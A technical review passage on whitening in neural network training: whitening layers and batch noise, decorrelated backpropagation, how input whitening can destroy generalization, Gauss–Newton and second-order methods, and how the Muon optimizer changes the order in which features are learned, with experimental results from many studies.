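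Stopping early can help even when the estimates are good. When every batch contained all 60,000 MNIST training images, a network with full whitening still trained more slowly and had a higher test error than one with five iterations. Huang and colleagues suggest that full whitening amplifies low-variance directions that contain mostly noise. Wadia and colleagues' argument that whitening can hurt generalization also concerns these directions.

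### Batch noise

Since a whitening layer uses statistics from the current batch, its output for a given image depends on the other images in the batch. In 2019 Huang's team proposed measuring this batch noise by whitening the same example with many random batches and taking the average distance of the outputs from their mean.

The 2020 study by Huang and colleagues, cited in the first section for its description of batch normalization, is mainly about this noise. They found that PCA whitening had the most noise and that larger batches hardly reduced it, as expected if the axes swap. Cholesky whitening had less noise, ZCA whitening less still, and batch normalization the least. In a four-layer network on MNIST, batch normalization trained better than full ZCA whitening, even though ZCA also removes correlations. But ZCA and Cholesky whitening in groups of 16 trained better than batch normalization.

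The results were worse in a 17-layer network on CIFAR-10. PCA whitening failed at every group size. ZCA whitening trained well in groups of 16 but failed in all larger groups because differentiating the eigendecomposition was numerically unstable, so those failures are weak evidence about the effect of noise. Cholesky whitening avoids that calculation and could whiten all features together, but the network then trained much worse than with groups. Iterative normalization worked best.

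The table gives the ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, of an 18-layer residual network as the researchers varied how many of its layers they whitened. The same network with batch normalization throughout reached 70.31%.

| Whitening method | First layer | First layer and final features | These and every second normalization layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZCA, in groups | 70.62 | unstable | unstable |
| Cholesky, in groups | 70.55 | 70.89 | 68.56 |
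| Iterative | 70.63 | 71.33 | 71.62 |

These versions average the covariance matrices over training and compute the whitening matrix from that average at the end. This generally worked a little better than averaging the whitening matrices. With PCA whitening, it scored 70.01% against 59.93%, probably because axes can swap from one whitening matrix to the next, so averaging the matrices mixes unrelated directions.

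A 50-layer network gained most of the benefit from very few whitening layers. Whitening the first layer and the final features raised its accuracy from 76.20% to 77.18% and took 7% more time. Replacing a third of the normalization layers as well raised accuracy to 77.28% but took 30% more time.

Noise can also help. When the same team trained generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce new images, full Cholesky whitening gave the best image-quality score but was also the most sensitive to training settings. *Iterative Normalization* leaves users to balance noise against whitening by choosing the number of iterations and the group size, and *Improving Generalization of Batch Whitening by Convolutional Unit Optimization* (2021) still describes that balance as difficult to find.

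### Decorrelated backpropagation

Dalm, Offergeld and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Deep Learning with Decorrelated Backpropagation*, avoid computing a new whitening matrix for each batch. Each layer instead has a matrix R that changes slowly during training. It turns the layer's input x into z = Rx, and the layer then applies its ordinary weights W to z. R starts as the identity matrix, and after each batch the update is

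R ← R − ε⟨(1 − κ)C + κV⟩R,

where the angle brackets are an average over examples and ε is a small learning rate. C contains the products zᵢzⱼ for different coordinates and zeros on the diagonal. V is a diagonal matrix with entries zᵢ² − 1. With κ = 0, the rule only removes correlations. A κ between 0 and 1 also pushes each variance toward 1, which gives whitening.

In the two-feature example, the off-diagonal entries of C start at 0.9. With κ = 0 and ε = 0.1, the first update changes the coordinates to x₁ − 0.09x₂ and x₂ − 0.09x₁, and their covariance falls to 0.73. With small enough steps, the covariance would go to zero and both variances would settle at about 0.44. So in this symmetric case, decorrelation alone is enough to give every direction the same variance.

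The rule is local because it uses only the layer's inputs and no information about the network's errors. Ordinary backpropagation trains W at the same time. Ahmad's *Correlations Are Ruining Your Gradient Descent* (2024) connects this set-up with natural gradient descent, which corrects each update for how strongly the weights affect the network's output. Decorrelating a layer's inputs supplies the part of the correction that depends on those inputs.

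In the main experiment, the researchers trained an 18-layer residual network on ImageNet for 50 epochs (passes through the data), with three random initializations. To save time, they decorrelated small image patches instead of whole feature maps and updated R from only 10% of each batch. They tuned the learning rates for both methods.

| | Ordinary backpropagation | Decorrelated, κ = 0 | Whitened, κ = 0.5 |
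|---|---|---|---|
| Best test accuracy | 54.1% | 54.8% | 55.2% |
| Epoch of best accuracy | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Hours to best accuracy | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The whitened network passed 54.1% accuracy after 1.5 hours, 59% less time than the baseline took, although each epoch took 13% longer. But the baseline was weak. The same architecture reached 70.3% in the 2020 batch-noise study, which followed a standard training recipe. Dalm and colleagues didn't augment the images with random crops or flips, and by the end of training their networks classified over 99% of the training images correctly. They also don't specify whether their networks kept batch normalization, which matters for a comparison with the earlier layers. In tests on four architectures, the advantage shrank somewhat as the networks grew, especially when measured in hours, because decorrelation took up more of the time.

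### Whitening the gradient instead

An optimizer can produce the same training path without changing the activations, by multiplying each layer's weight gradient by Σ⁻¹. Suppose a layer whitens its input with a matrix T and then applies weights W, so that it acts as a single weight matrix W̃ = WT. If G is the gradient for W̃, the gradient for W is GTᵀ, so a step on W with learning rate η changes W̃ by −ηGTᵀT. This equals −ηGΣ⁻¹, because TᵀT = Σ⁻¹ for a whitening matrix.

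Markovich-Golan, Battash and Bleiweiss (2020), in *Feature Whitening via Gradient Transformation for Improved Convergence*, derive this equivalence but don't apply full whitening in practice, because they expect low-variance directions to contain mostly noise. They estimate how many directions carry signal and leave the gradient unchanged along the others. Their formula gives about 1.2 signal directions for the two-feature example, so only the sum would count as signal. Their method would multiply the gradient by 0.53 along the sum and leave it unchanged along the difference, whereas full whitening would multiply it by 10 along the difference.

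Their networks converged in fewer epochs, but final accuracy was on par with the baseline or slightly above it. A 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 reached 73.0% without whitening and 73.5% with it. A 50-layer network on ImageNet went from 75.7% to 75.9%. A version that needs less computation, because it adjusts one high-variance direction at a time, reached 73.0% on CIFAR-100 and 76.0% on ImageNet. They report no running times, so it is unclear whether training also took less time. Against this strong baseline, final accuracy improved much less than the speed-ups for decorrelated backpropagation might suggest.

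### Speed and accuracy, but not features

These experiments measured how fast the loss fell, how accurate the networks became, and how well the layers decorrelated their inputs. Huang and colleagues (2018) also measured the condition number (the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest) of a matrix that describes how sensitive the network's output is to its last-layer weights. Their whitening layer gave the lowest condition number of the methods they compared. Together, the results are good evidence that moderate whitening makes image classifiers easier to train.

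None of the experiments tested which features the networks learned. In the linear example at the start, whitening reduced reliance on an irrelevant feature that accompanied the relevant one. To see whether a whitening layer does the same, one could train a classifier on photographs in which cows usually stand on grass and test it on cows on beaches. The test images in these studies came from the same collections as the training images, so a network that relied on irrelevant features such as grass could score just as well. The better accuracy may come from using more features, from faster optimization or from the regularizing effect of batch noise. The layers described here were designed for training speed and accuracy, but a later layer, Concept Whitening, addresses what a network represents by aligning coordinates with named concepts.

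### Transformers and current large models

In *Decorrelation Speeds Up Vision Transformers* (2025), Carrigg, van Gastel and colleagues applied decorrelated backpropagation to a transformer, the architecture most large language models use. They trained a mid-sized vision transformer as a masked autoencoder, which hides 75% of the patches in an image and learns to reconstruct them. They trained it on a random 10% of ImageNet, about 128,000 images.

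Each epoch took 37.3% longer, but the decorrelated network reached the baseline's best validation loss in 21.1% less time, or 4.6 hours sooner. With equal training time, its loss was 1.3% lower. The researchers then fine-tuned both networks to label image regions, again with 10% of the usual data. The overlap with the correct regions was 0.196 for the decorrelated network and 0.185 for the baseline.

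Decorrelating the decoder, the part that reconstructs the image, made training erratic and sometimes stopped it from converging, so Carrigg and colleagues used the method only in the encoder. When they trained for longer, the loss rose again near the end. They think this happened because the learning rate for the weights shrank over time while the learning rate for R stayed constant. They also caution that the results may not carry over to larger-scale training.

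Large language models do not generally use whitening layers today. Their usual normalization layers rescale each activation vector by its own statistics and leave correlations between coordinates in place. *ICA Lens* (2026), which presents a method for interpreting language models, gives indirect evidence of this. It describes the models' raw activations as highly anisotropic and has to normalize and whiten them before its analysis. One likely reason models don't use whitening layers is the size of the matrices involved. For activations with 8,192 coordinates, the covariance matrix has 67 million entries, and a network would need one for every layer it whitened.

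Some specialized networks still use whitening layers. *REVNET* (2026), a transformer that fills in missing parts of three-dimensional scans, uses a ZCA-based layer for all its normalization because the ZCA matrix rotates with the input. Rotating an object therefore rotates the network's output in the same way.

In 2026, several research groups applied whitening to weight updates instead, as Markovich-Golan and colleagues had done:

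- *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)* (2026) multiplies gradients by the inverse of the activation covariance before passing them to a standard optimizer. This is cheap even for a language model's first layer, which has one input per vocabulary item. Only one of those inputs is active at a time, so the matrix is diagonal and its entries are simply token counts.
- *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) uses a similar correction to train networks that convert robot movements into discrete symbols. The aim is to stop a few high-variance features from dominating the updates.
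- *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) trains language models with an optimizer that limits the size of each update in whitened coordinates, for the same reason.

Muon, an optimizer already in use for large language models, equalizes the update matrix itself without using the activation covariance. All these methods leave the finished network with no extra layer to run. The whitening matrices described above are also fixed after training, and *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026) notes that such matrices can be folded into the weights of the next layer, which reduces this advantage. The remaining drawbacks of whitening matrices are limited to training, when they take memory and time to update and risk causing instability.

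## Training on whitened data can prevent generalization

Whitening layers transform activations repeatedly while a network trains. A simpler and older practice is to whiten the inputs once, before training begins. Wadia and colleagues prove that a network trained on whitened inputs can fit its training data perfectly and still do no better than chance on new data. The harm depends mainly on the number of examples per input dimension.

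### What a dense first layer can use

Suppose the columns of a matrix X are n examples with d features each. Two matrices summarize them:

F = XXᵀ and K = XᵀX.

F is a d × d matrix that compares features. If the data have mean zero, it is n times their covariance matrix. K is an n × n matrix that compares examples, and its entry in row i and column j is the inner product of examples i and j. K determines every length, angle and distance among the examples, but not how they are oriented in the original space.

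The theorem concerns networks with a dense first layer, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the inputs. The starting weights must be isotropic, meaning that their distribution favours no direction, as with independent Gaussian weights of equal variance. Gradient descent can then use the training inputs only through K. The proof concerns the first layer's outputs, Z = WX, where W is the layer's weight matrix:

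1. Before training, K determines the distribution of Z. With Gaussian weights of variance s², one unit's outputs on the n examples are jointly Gaussian with covariance s²K. For other isotropic weights, rotating all the examples together leaves the distribution of Z unchanged, and K contains everything about them that survives a rotation.
2. A training step changes W by −ηDXᵀ, where η is the learning rate and D contains the derivatives of the loss with respect to Z. The step therefore changes Z by −ηDXᵀX, which is −ηDK.
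3. The later layers receive only Z. Both D and the updates to the later weights therefore depend only on Z, the later weights and the labels.
4. So if the inputs have affected Z and the later weights only through K before a step, the same holds after it, and hence throughout training.
5. For a new example, each step changes the first layer's outputs by −ηDk, where k lists the example's inner products with the training examples. The predictions therefore depend only on the training labels and on inner products among the training and test examples.

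The later layers can be of any kind, and the proof also covers training in mini-batches.

### All examples become equally distant

Whitening sets the nonzero eigenvalues of F to 1 (leaving out the factor n), and K always has the same nonzero eigenvalues as F. If there are no more examples than dimensions, and no example is a linear combination of the others, all n eigenvalues of K become 1, so K is the identity matrix. Every example then has length 1, is at right angles to all the others, and lies √2 away from each of them.

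For instance, suppose (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0) represent two pictures of cats, and (0, 0, 1) a picture of a truck. The cat pictures are 0.1 apart, and each is about 1.41 from the truck picture. After whitening, all three distances are about 1.41. Whitening removes any clusters in the data in the same way, so K no longer shows which examples are alike. Subtracting the mean first changes K slightly but still leaves all the distances equal.

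### Whitening with and without the test data

The harm is greatest when the whitening matrix is computed from the training and test inputs together, and the total number of inputs is no more than their number of dimensions. Every test example is then at right angles to every training example, so k is zero. It follows from step 5 that training never changes the first layer's outputs for a test example. These outputs keep their random starting values, which contain no information about the label, so the network's test accuracy can't exceed chance.

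People usually compute the whitening matrix from the training data alone, so K is the identity only for the training examples. The weights of the later layers still can't depend on the training inputs, only on the labels, but k is no longer zero. It contains the coefficients that best rebuild the test input from the training inputs. If the best reconstruction of a test image is 0.6 of one training image plus 0.4 of another, training changes the first layer's outputs for the test image by 0.6 times the change for the one plus 0.4 times the change for the other. This interpolation is the only way the training inputs can help the network generalize.

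Whitening harms linear models less. If the weights start at zero and training continues to convergence, whitening on the training data leaves the predictions unchanged, even with fewer examples than dimensions. But the model loses the benefit of learning high-variance directions first and stopping early. In Wadia and colleagues' linear experiments, models trained faster on whitened data, but their best test accuracy during training was always worse.

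### How many numbers whitening removes

With more examples than dimensions, K keeps some information after whitening. Wadia and colleagues measure how much by counting the independent numbers in K. X contains nd numbers, but K doesn't depend on the orientation of the data, which accounts for d(d − 1)/2 of them. With 10 dimensions and 20 examples, K therefore has 200 − 45 = 155 independent numbers before whitening. After whitening on all the data, it has at most (n − d)d = 100. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the count falls from 9,955 to at most 9,900.

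The loss is 55 in both cases because whitening fixes every entry of F, a symmetric 10 × 10 matrix with 55 free entries. The loss doesn't grow with the number of examples, so its share of the total falls from 35% to 0.6%. With only 10 examples, whitening reduces the count from 55 to zero.

The count gives every number equal weight, although some matter more for prediction than others. For 50,000 colour images with 3,072 pixel values each, whitening removes only about 3% of the numbers, but the experiments show that removing them can still harm generalization.

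### Experiments on digits and photographs

Wadia and colleagues trained each model on raw and whitened copies of the same images, using subsets of many sizes. The linear model's inputs were 512 features from an untrained convolutional network.

| Model and data | Training images | Whitened with test data | Whitened on training data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, CIFAR-10 | 128 to 5,120 | Chance level with fewer images than dimensions | Worse than raw data |
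| Three-layer dense network, MNIST | 8 to 60,000 | 10% accuracy (chance) up to 276 images in total | Worse than raw data |
| Three-layer dense network, CIFAR-10 | Up to 50,000 | 10% accuracy up to 3,072 images in total | Worse than raw data |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 10 to 40,960 | Not tested | Worse than raw data, even beyond 3,072 images |

MNIST images have 784 pixels, but many are blank in almost every image, and the researchers found only 276 dimensions with appreciable variation. In both dense networks, accuracy recovered gradually once there were more images than dimensions. On CIFAR-10, a 20% gap in performance remained with the largest training set, which had over ten times as many images as dimensions.

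The theorem doesn't cover the residual network, because its first layer applies small filters across the image instead of a dense matrix, and its starting weights were not isotropic. Whitening still lowered the network's accuracy, but accuracy began to recover before the number of images reached the number of dimensions. Wadia and colleagues suggest that an architecture designed for images can make up for some of the lost information.

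Poor estimates of the covariance matrix don't explain the harm. For the linear model, the researchers also tried computing the whitening matrix from all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, whatever the size of the training set, and this helped only slightly. The dense networks used the same learning rates for raw and whitened data, so separate tuning might have narrowed the gap. With large datasets, however, the dense networks needed about a hundredth as many passes through whitened CIFAR-10 images to reach the same training accuracy.

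### Second-order optimization as whitening

Newton's method is called a second-order method because it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. For a linear model with squared error, the Hessian is F. Multiplying the gradient by F⁻¹ has the same effect as whitening the inputs, as with the gradient transformations described earlier. Newton's method on raw data and gradient descent on whitened data therefore make identical predictions at every step if their initial predictions are the same. The two methods also coincided in Wadia and colleagues' linear experiment.

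*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) contains a related proof for dense networks. If the first layer starts at zero, a network trained with Newton's method makes the same predictions after any invertible linear change of its inputs. Whitening is such a change when there are at least as many examples as dimensions, so differences in variance between the original input directions can't help the network.

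Very wide networks behave almost like linear models in their parameters, so the equivalence extends to them. The relevant dimension is then the number of parameters, which can be in the millions, so Wadia and colleagues predict that second-order methods will do harm at much larger dataset sizes than input whitening does.

For ordinary networks, researchers usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which treats the network as linear around its current weights. *Error whitening* (2026) argues that this does more than approximate Newton's method. A Gauss–Newton step in effect applies Newton's method to the network's outputs instead of its weights, then finds the weight update that comes closest, by a weighted measure, to producing the resulting change in outputs. The paper uses this difference to explain why Gauss–Newton often works better than Newton's method in practice.

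Wadia and colleagues compared Gauss–Newton with gradient descent on a small convolutional network, using up to 10,240 raw CIFAR-10 images. Gauss–Newton reached its best validation loss in about a hundredth of the steps. It also reached a lower training loss but a higher test loss.

### Whitening only the strongest directions

Regularization changed this result. Wadia and colleagues multiplied the gradient by

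((1 − λ)B + λI)⁻¹,

where B is the Gauss–Newton matrix. Setting λ to 0 gives Gauss–Newton, and setting it to 1 gives gradient descent. With 10,240 images, every value they tried below 1 needed fewer steps than gradient descent to reach its best validation loss. Some intermediate values, around 0.5, also gave a lower test loss.

With λ = 0.5, a direction with eigenvalue μ in B learns at a rate proportional to 2μ/(μ + 1). Strong directions learn at nearly equal rates. For example, eigenvalues of 100 and 10 give 1.98 and 1.82. Weak directions still learn slowly and keep most of their original ratio, so eigenvalues of 0.1 and 0.01 give 0.18 and 0.02. Wadia and colleagues think that ignoring differences among the strong directions helped on this dataset.

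The same remedy works for input whitening. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) describes ZCA whitening with a ridge term of ε times the average variance. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023) reports that this significantly improves image classification with convolutional kernels, which imitate infinitely wide convolutional networks. It used ε = 0.1 for some kernels and ε = 3 for another. For the two features with a correlation of 0.9, ε = 0.1 would reduce the ratio of variances from 19 to 1.9, but ε = 3 would reduce it only to 12.

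### Adam and whitening layers

The theorem relies on gradient descent treating all directions alike. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) shows that when the data is rotated, gradient descent learns the same function in rotated form, with or without momentum. Adam, a very common optimizer, adjusts the step for each weight separately, so its result depends on the coordinate axes. With Adam, step 2 of the proof fails, and the network may use information that K doesn't contain.

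The theorem doesn't cover whitening layers inside a network either, because their inputs come from earlier layers, which learn from the raw data and adjust to the whitening. The count of numbers still suggests why whitening in groups might help. Whitening 128 features together over a batch of 256 examples cuts the count for that batch by a third, while whitening a group of 16 cuts that group's count by only about 3%. This could be one reason Huang and colleagues got much worse results with full Cholesky whitening than with whitening in groups. But large groups also make the covariance estimates noisier, so the experiments don't show whether lost information was the cause.

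### When whitening helps generalization

In *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020) reached a less negative conclusion at about the same time. They studied linear regression with more dimensions than examples, trained until it fits the labels exactly. One of their methods multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the true covariance matrix, which is equivalent to whitening the data with perfect knowledge of its distribution.

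If the labels are noisy enough, this method generalizes better than gradient descent. Of all the linear functions that fit the training labels, it selects the one with the smallest average squared output over the whole population, which limits the error caused by fitting noise. With clean labels, gradient descent does better when the signal is spread evenly over the features or lies along high-variance directions, and whitening does better when the signal is concentrated in low-variance directions. Whitening with the training sample's own covariance removes the advantage, because training then reaches the same solution as gradient descent.

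Yoshida and Nitanda (2025), in *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?*, extend the K-matrix theorem to methods that multiply the first layer's gradient by a matrix P. With a matching initialization, the network can use the inputs only through XᵀPX. They set P = F^p, which gives a direction with variance λ a weight proportional to λ^(p+1). In the two-feature example, gradient descent (p = 0) weights the strong direction 19 times as much as the weak one, whitening (p = −1) weights them equally, and p = −2 reverses the 19-to-1 ratio.

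They trained small networks on 200 noisy examples with ten features. Larger values of p gave lower test errors when only the highest-variance direction carried the signal, while smaller values were better when only the lowest-variance direction carried it.

A second experiment tested which features the networks relied on, as the studies of whitening layers had not. Yoshida and Nitanda added faint noise to MNIST images, different for each digit class, so that either the digit or the noise was enough to predict the label. At test time, they made one of the two misleading. All the optimizers had near-perfect accuracy on ordinary validation images. When the noise was misleading, gradient descent did better than second-order methods. When the digit was misleading, the order reversed. Whitening therefore reduces reliance on spurious features if they have high variance, and increases it if they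 have low variance. (For linear probes, Holstege and colleagues report that whitening improves robustness to spurious features.)

Equal treatment (p = −1) was best when the next task was unknown. Yoshida and Nitanda trained a network on one task, froze its first layer and refitted the second layer to a task whose signal was at the opposite end of the spectrum. The error on the second task was lowest with p = −1, regardless of which end the first task's signal was at.

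*On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (2025) makes a stronger case for second-order methods. It proves that stochastic gradient descent fails to learn useful features in a two-layer model with anisotropic inputs, so unequal variances can prevent feature learning, just as removing them can. It also shows that a layer-by-layer second-order method greatly improves the features. Batch normalization and Adam-like scaling don't solve the problem.

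### Why tuning doesn't settle the matter

Larsson (2026), in *Feature Normalization under Finite Training Budgets*, tests whether a better learning rate or stopping time makes whitening unnecessary or harmless. The test uses a linear model with two independent yes-or-no features, one present in half the examples and the other rare. Because the features are uncorrelated, standardizing them also whitens them. If the rare feature is present in one example in 10,000, its variance is about 2,500 times smaller than the other's, and without scaling, training fits its weight that much more slowly.

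Larsson gave each method its best constant learning rate and stopping time, with enough data for the rare feature to appear roughly one to four times. He measured the error on examples that have the rare feature. Standardization did better when the rare feature had the larger effect, and unscaled training did better when the common feature did. One learning rate controls both weights, so tuning it can't change how fast they learn relative to each other, and raising it to learn the rare feature faster also adds noise to the common feature's weight.

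### Gauss–Newton in larger networks

Studies of second-order optimization in larger networks disagree. *Exact, Tractable Gauss-Newton Optimization in Deep Reversible Architectures Reveal Poor Generalization* (Buffelli, McGowan and colleagues, 2024) used networks whose invertible structure makes exact Gauss–Newton steps practical to compute. On a fixed set of 1,024 images, Gauss–Newton reduced the training loss of the paper's 147-million-parameter CIFAR-10 network much faster than Adam or stochastic gradient descent.

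On the full dataset, in batches of 1,024, the network soon stopped improving under Gauss–Newton, even on the training images. Each step greatly reduced the loss on the current batch, but the improvement carried over poorly to other batches. Smaller learning rates and weight decay didn't help. Buffelli and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of feature learning, since the network's internal representations barely changed. However, the representations also barely changed under stochastic gradient descent, which eventually overtook Gauss–Newton, so this can't be the whole explanation.

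In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) had much better results with language models of up to 150 million parameters. Gauss–Newton reached their target validation loss in 54 steps, compared with 292 for SOAP, the best of the existing optimizers they tested. SOAP approximately whitens gradients, which is closely related to Gauss–Newton. *Understanding SOAP from the Perspective of Gradient Whitening* (2025) explains that, for the loss language models use, the gradients' covariance matrix equals the Gauss–Newton matrix if one samples the labels from the model's own predictions.

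Gauss–Newton reduced the number of steps, but the model didn't learn more from a given amount of text. Each of the 54 steps used 240 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 13 billion in total. When Abreu and colleagues limited training to 3 billion tokens, Gauss–Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 very large steps. AdamW, a standard optimizer, reached 3.4 with many small steps, but its loss stayed above 4.4 when its steps were as large as Gauss–Newton's.

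The amount of data per step may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Buffelli and colleagues trained a network with 147 million parameters on 1,024 images at a time, whereas Abreu and colleagues' language model had more tokens in each batch than parameters. Abreu and colleagues also only approximated each Gauss–Newton step, by running the optimizer Muon for a limited number of iterations, and limited the size of each update. These limits may have acted as regularization, which Buffelli and colleagues' method couldn't easily accommodate.

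## Muon and the equalizing of weight updates

Muon, the optimizer that Abreu and colleagues used to approximate their Gauss–Newton steps, is a form of whitening. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced it in 2024. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, mention DeepSeek's V4 language model among the systems trained with it. Muon equalizes the weight updates, which makes training faster but also changes the order in which a network learns features.

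### From USVᵀ to UVᵀ

A layer's weight matrix and its gradient G both have one row per output and one column per input. The singular value decomposition G = USVᵀ splits the gradient into components. Each component links an input direction (a column of V) to an output direction (a column of U), and its singular value, on the diagonal of S, gives its strength. Gradient descent changes the weights along each component in proportion to that strength. In *Muon in Vision Transformers*, Southworth, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained vision transformers whose gradients had singular values spanning two to four orders of magnitude, so a few directions would dominate each gradient descent update.

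Muon averages G over recent steps, then replaces the average's singular value decomposition, USVᵀ, with UVᵀ. This keeps the directions but sets every nonzero singular value to 1. For example, an update with rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) has singular values 1.9 and 0.1, and Muon turns it into the identity matrix.

Computing an exact decomposition at every step would be too slow, so Muon uses an approximation called the Newton–Schulz iteration. Boissin, Massena and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong for Convolutions, but Empirically Effective*, give a simple version. After scaling the update so that no singular value exceeds 1, one repeats

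X ← (1 + β)X − βXXᵀX.

With β = ½, each step changes every singular value s to ½(3s − s³) and leaves the directions the same. Dividing the example matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries gives singular values of 0.999 and 0.053. The smaller one reaches 0.38 after five steps and 0.99 after nine. Implementations typically run about five steps, often using a fifth-order version that raises small values faster.

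With β = ½, this is the iteration from Huang's whitening layers, applied to the update. Boissin and colleagues found that orthogonalizing the updates of convolutional layers more exactly didn't consistently improve training either, and that extra iterations could make it worse.

### How Muon resembles and differs from whitening activations

Frans, Abbeel and Levine (2025), in *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?*, connect Muon to whitening with the identity

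UVᵀ = (GGᵀ)^(−1/2)G.

This is the ZCA formula without mean subtraction, where the columns of G are the data points and GGᵀ is their covariance matrix. UVᵀ is the closest matrix to G whose singular values are all 1, just as ZCA gives the whitened data closest to the original.

Muon doesn't use the covariance of the activations, however, and they can remain correlated. In a linear model with whitened activations, the weight along every direction closes the same share of its remaining distance to the correct value in a given time, whereas Muon moves every weight by the same amount, whatever the distance. If the correct weights along two directions are 4 and 1 and both start at zero, the model with whitened activations has learned 2 and 0.5 at the halfway point, while the model trained with Muon has learned 1 and 1 when the smaller weight is complete.

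Muon also equalizes only the current averaged update. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) distinguishes this from methods such as SOAP, which whiten with a covariance matrix estimated over many steps and so also account for how much each direction usually varies.

### Learning features in sequence or all at once

Theorists usually study spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of Muon that uses the exact decomposition and no momentum. They often apply it to a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them.

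Consider two layers and inputs that are already white. The correlations between inputs and outputs form a matrix, and each of its singular values s is the strength of one component of the task. Each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights, so under gradient descent a component grows in proportion to how much of it the network has already learned. Starting from a small value σ₀, the learned strength after time t is

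σ(t) = s/(1 + (s/σ₀ − 1)e^(−2st)).

For spectral gradient descent starting near zero, it is

σ(t) = min(t², s).

Take two components with strengths 4 and 1, and σ₀ = 0.001. Gradient descent has learned 90% of the strong component at t = 1.3, when it has learned only 1.4% of the weak one. The weak one reaches 90% at t = 4.6. Spectral gradient descent learns both at the same rate until t = 1, when the weak component is complete and the strong one is a quarter learned. The strong one is complete at t = 2. (The two methods' time scales aren't comparable, but the order of learning is.)

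Equalizing the updates therefore stops a two-layer network from learning its strongest component first, but whitening the inputs doesn't. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) proves the equal-rate result for linear networks of any depth. It also shows that with more layers, the network finishes learning the different components closer together in time.

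Between learning one component and the next, gradient descent slows down near a saddle point, where the gradient almost vanishes although the loss could still fall. Spectral gradient descent avoids these delays, and Dragutinović and colleagues say this is why it is faster. But gradient descent also passes through simpler solutions, with one component, then two, and so on. Dragutinović and colleagues argue that this simplicity bias works like a curriculum, and that Muon loses it.

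They derive a similar result for a simplified attention layer, where gradient descent learns the attention heads one at a time and spectral gradient descent learns them together. In a simulation with 20 heads and a two-component task, gradient descent used only as many heads as the task needed, while spectral gradient descent used all 20.

Another drawback of equal steps is that the update along a component stays full-sized even when the network has almost learned it and little error remains. In Dragutinović and colleagues' simulations, the learned strengths overshot and oscillated, even with momentum.

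### Digits with a label-revealing pixel

To see whether nonlinear networks behave similarly, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits. They lit one pixel in each image, at a different position for each digit, so either the digit or the pixel alone could predict the label. They then tested the network on images without the pixel, and on misaligned images in which the pixel indicated the preceding digit.

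With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the network relied on the digit for much longer. After ten passes through the data, its answers on misaligned images still matched the digit more often than the pixel, while the Muon network's answers matched the pixel more often. Linear probes recovered both features perfectly from the last hidden layer of both networks, so the choice of optimizer affected how heavily the output relied on each feature, not whether the network represented it.

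On digits without the pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon if the training pixel was dim, but a lower one if it was bright. Dragutinović and colleagues attribute this to SGD favouring the dominant feature, which is the digit when the pixel is dim and the pixel when it is bright. The pattern was similar on misaligned images when only 95% or 90% of the training images had the extra pixel. Yoshida and Nitanda's experiment with faint noise on MNIST also fits this explanation. To stop training at peak accuracy, developers would need test images without the spurious feature, which they may not have.

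### A task shared by seven domains

The routing task tests whether a network finds a structure that several tasks share. It has seven input domains and seven output domains, as a toy version of a model that handles text, images and sound. Each input domain represents the numbers 1 to 4 with its own four perpendicular vectors. The network has to map each number to the same target vector, whichever domains are used. Each domain has its own linear encoder or decoder, and all the domains share one 64 × 64 hidden layer.

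Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on only two output domains for each input domain, which is 14 of the 49 possible pairs. The networks trained with SGD and with spectral gradient descent both fitted these pairs perfectly. The SGD network also gave the correct outputs for the 35 unseen pairs, and its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, the minimum for the task. The network trained with spectral gradient descent did poorly on the unseen pairs, and its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank (a measure of how many directions carry appreciable weight).

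This is likely because a shared solution receives gradients from every pair, so under SGD it grows faster than a solution specific to one pair. Equalizing the update removes this advantage.

### A small transformer

The third experiment trained a two-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer to continue sequences that count around a cycle of eight numbers in fixed steps. The training sequences used steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test used −2. The transformer predicted the new sequences nearly as well as those with a step of 2 when trained with SGD, but poorly when trained with Muon. The same difference appeared with three or four heads per layer, and when −1 was the step left out of training.

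This is weak evidence about language models. The transformer had no feed-forward layers or layer normalization and was trained with squared-error loss. When Dragutinović and colleagues added either component, or switched to the cross-entropy loss that language models use, SGD failed on the new step too. It also performed poorly with smaller heads. Adam and AdamW, the usual optimizers for transformers, also failed in the original set-up, so the result doesn't favour them over Muon.

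### Noise from small batches

The theory assumes exact gradients, but in practice each update comes from a batch of examples. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that the resulting noise can restore the strongest-first order. Spectral gradient descent in effect keeps only the sign of each component's gradient. When the noise is large, that sign is often wrong, and over many steps the wrong-way steps partly cancel the right ones, so the average step is again roughly proportional to the gradient. For example, with noise of standard deviation 1, a gradient of 0.1 produces an average step of 0.08, and a gradient of 0.2 produces one of 0.16.

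Their simulations of matrix factorization confirm this, but the effect was very small in a 162-million-parameter language model trained with Muon. Quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by 0.6%, or by 0.3% when the learning rate rose with the batch size. Noise also didn't prevent the problems in Dragutinović and colleagues' experiments, which used 14 examples per batch for routing and 64 for the digits.

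### Rare facts and weak features

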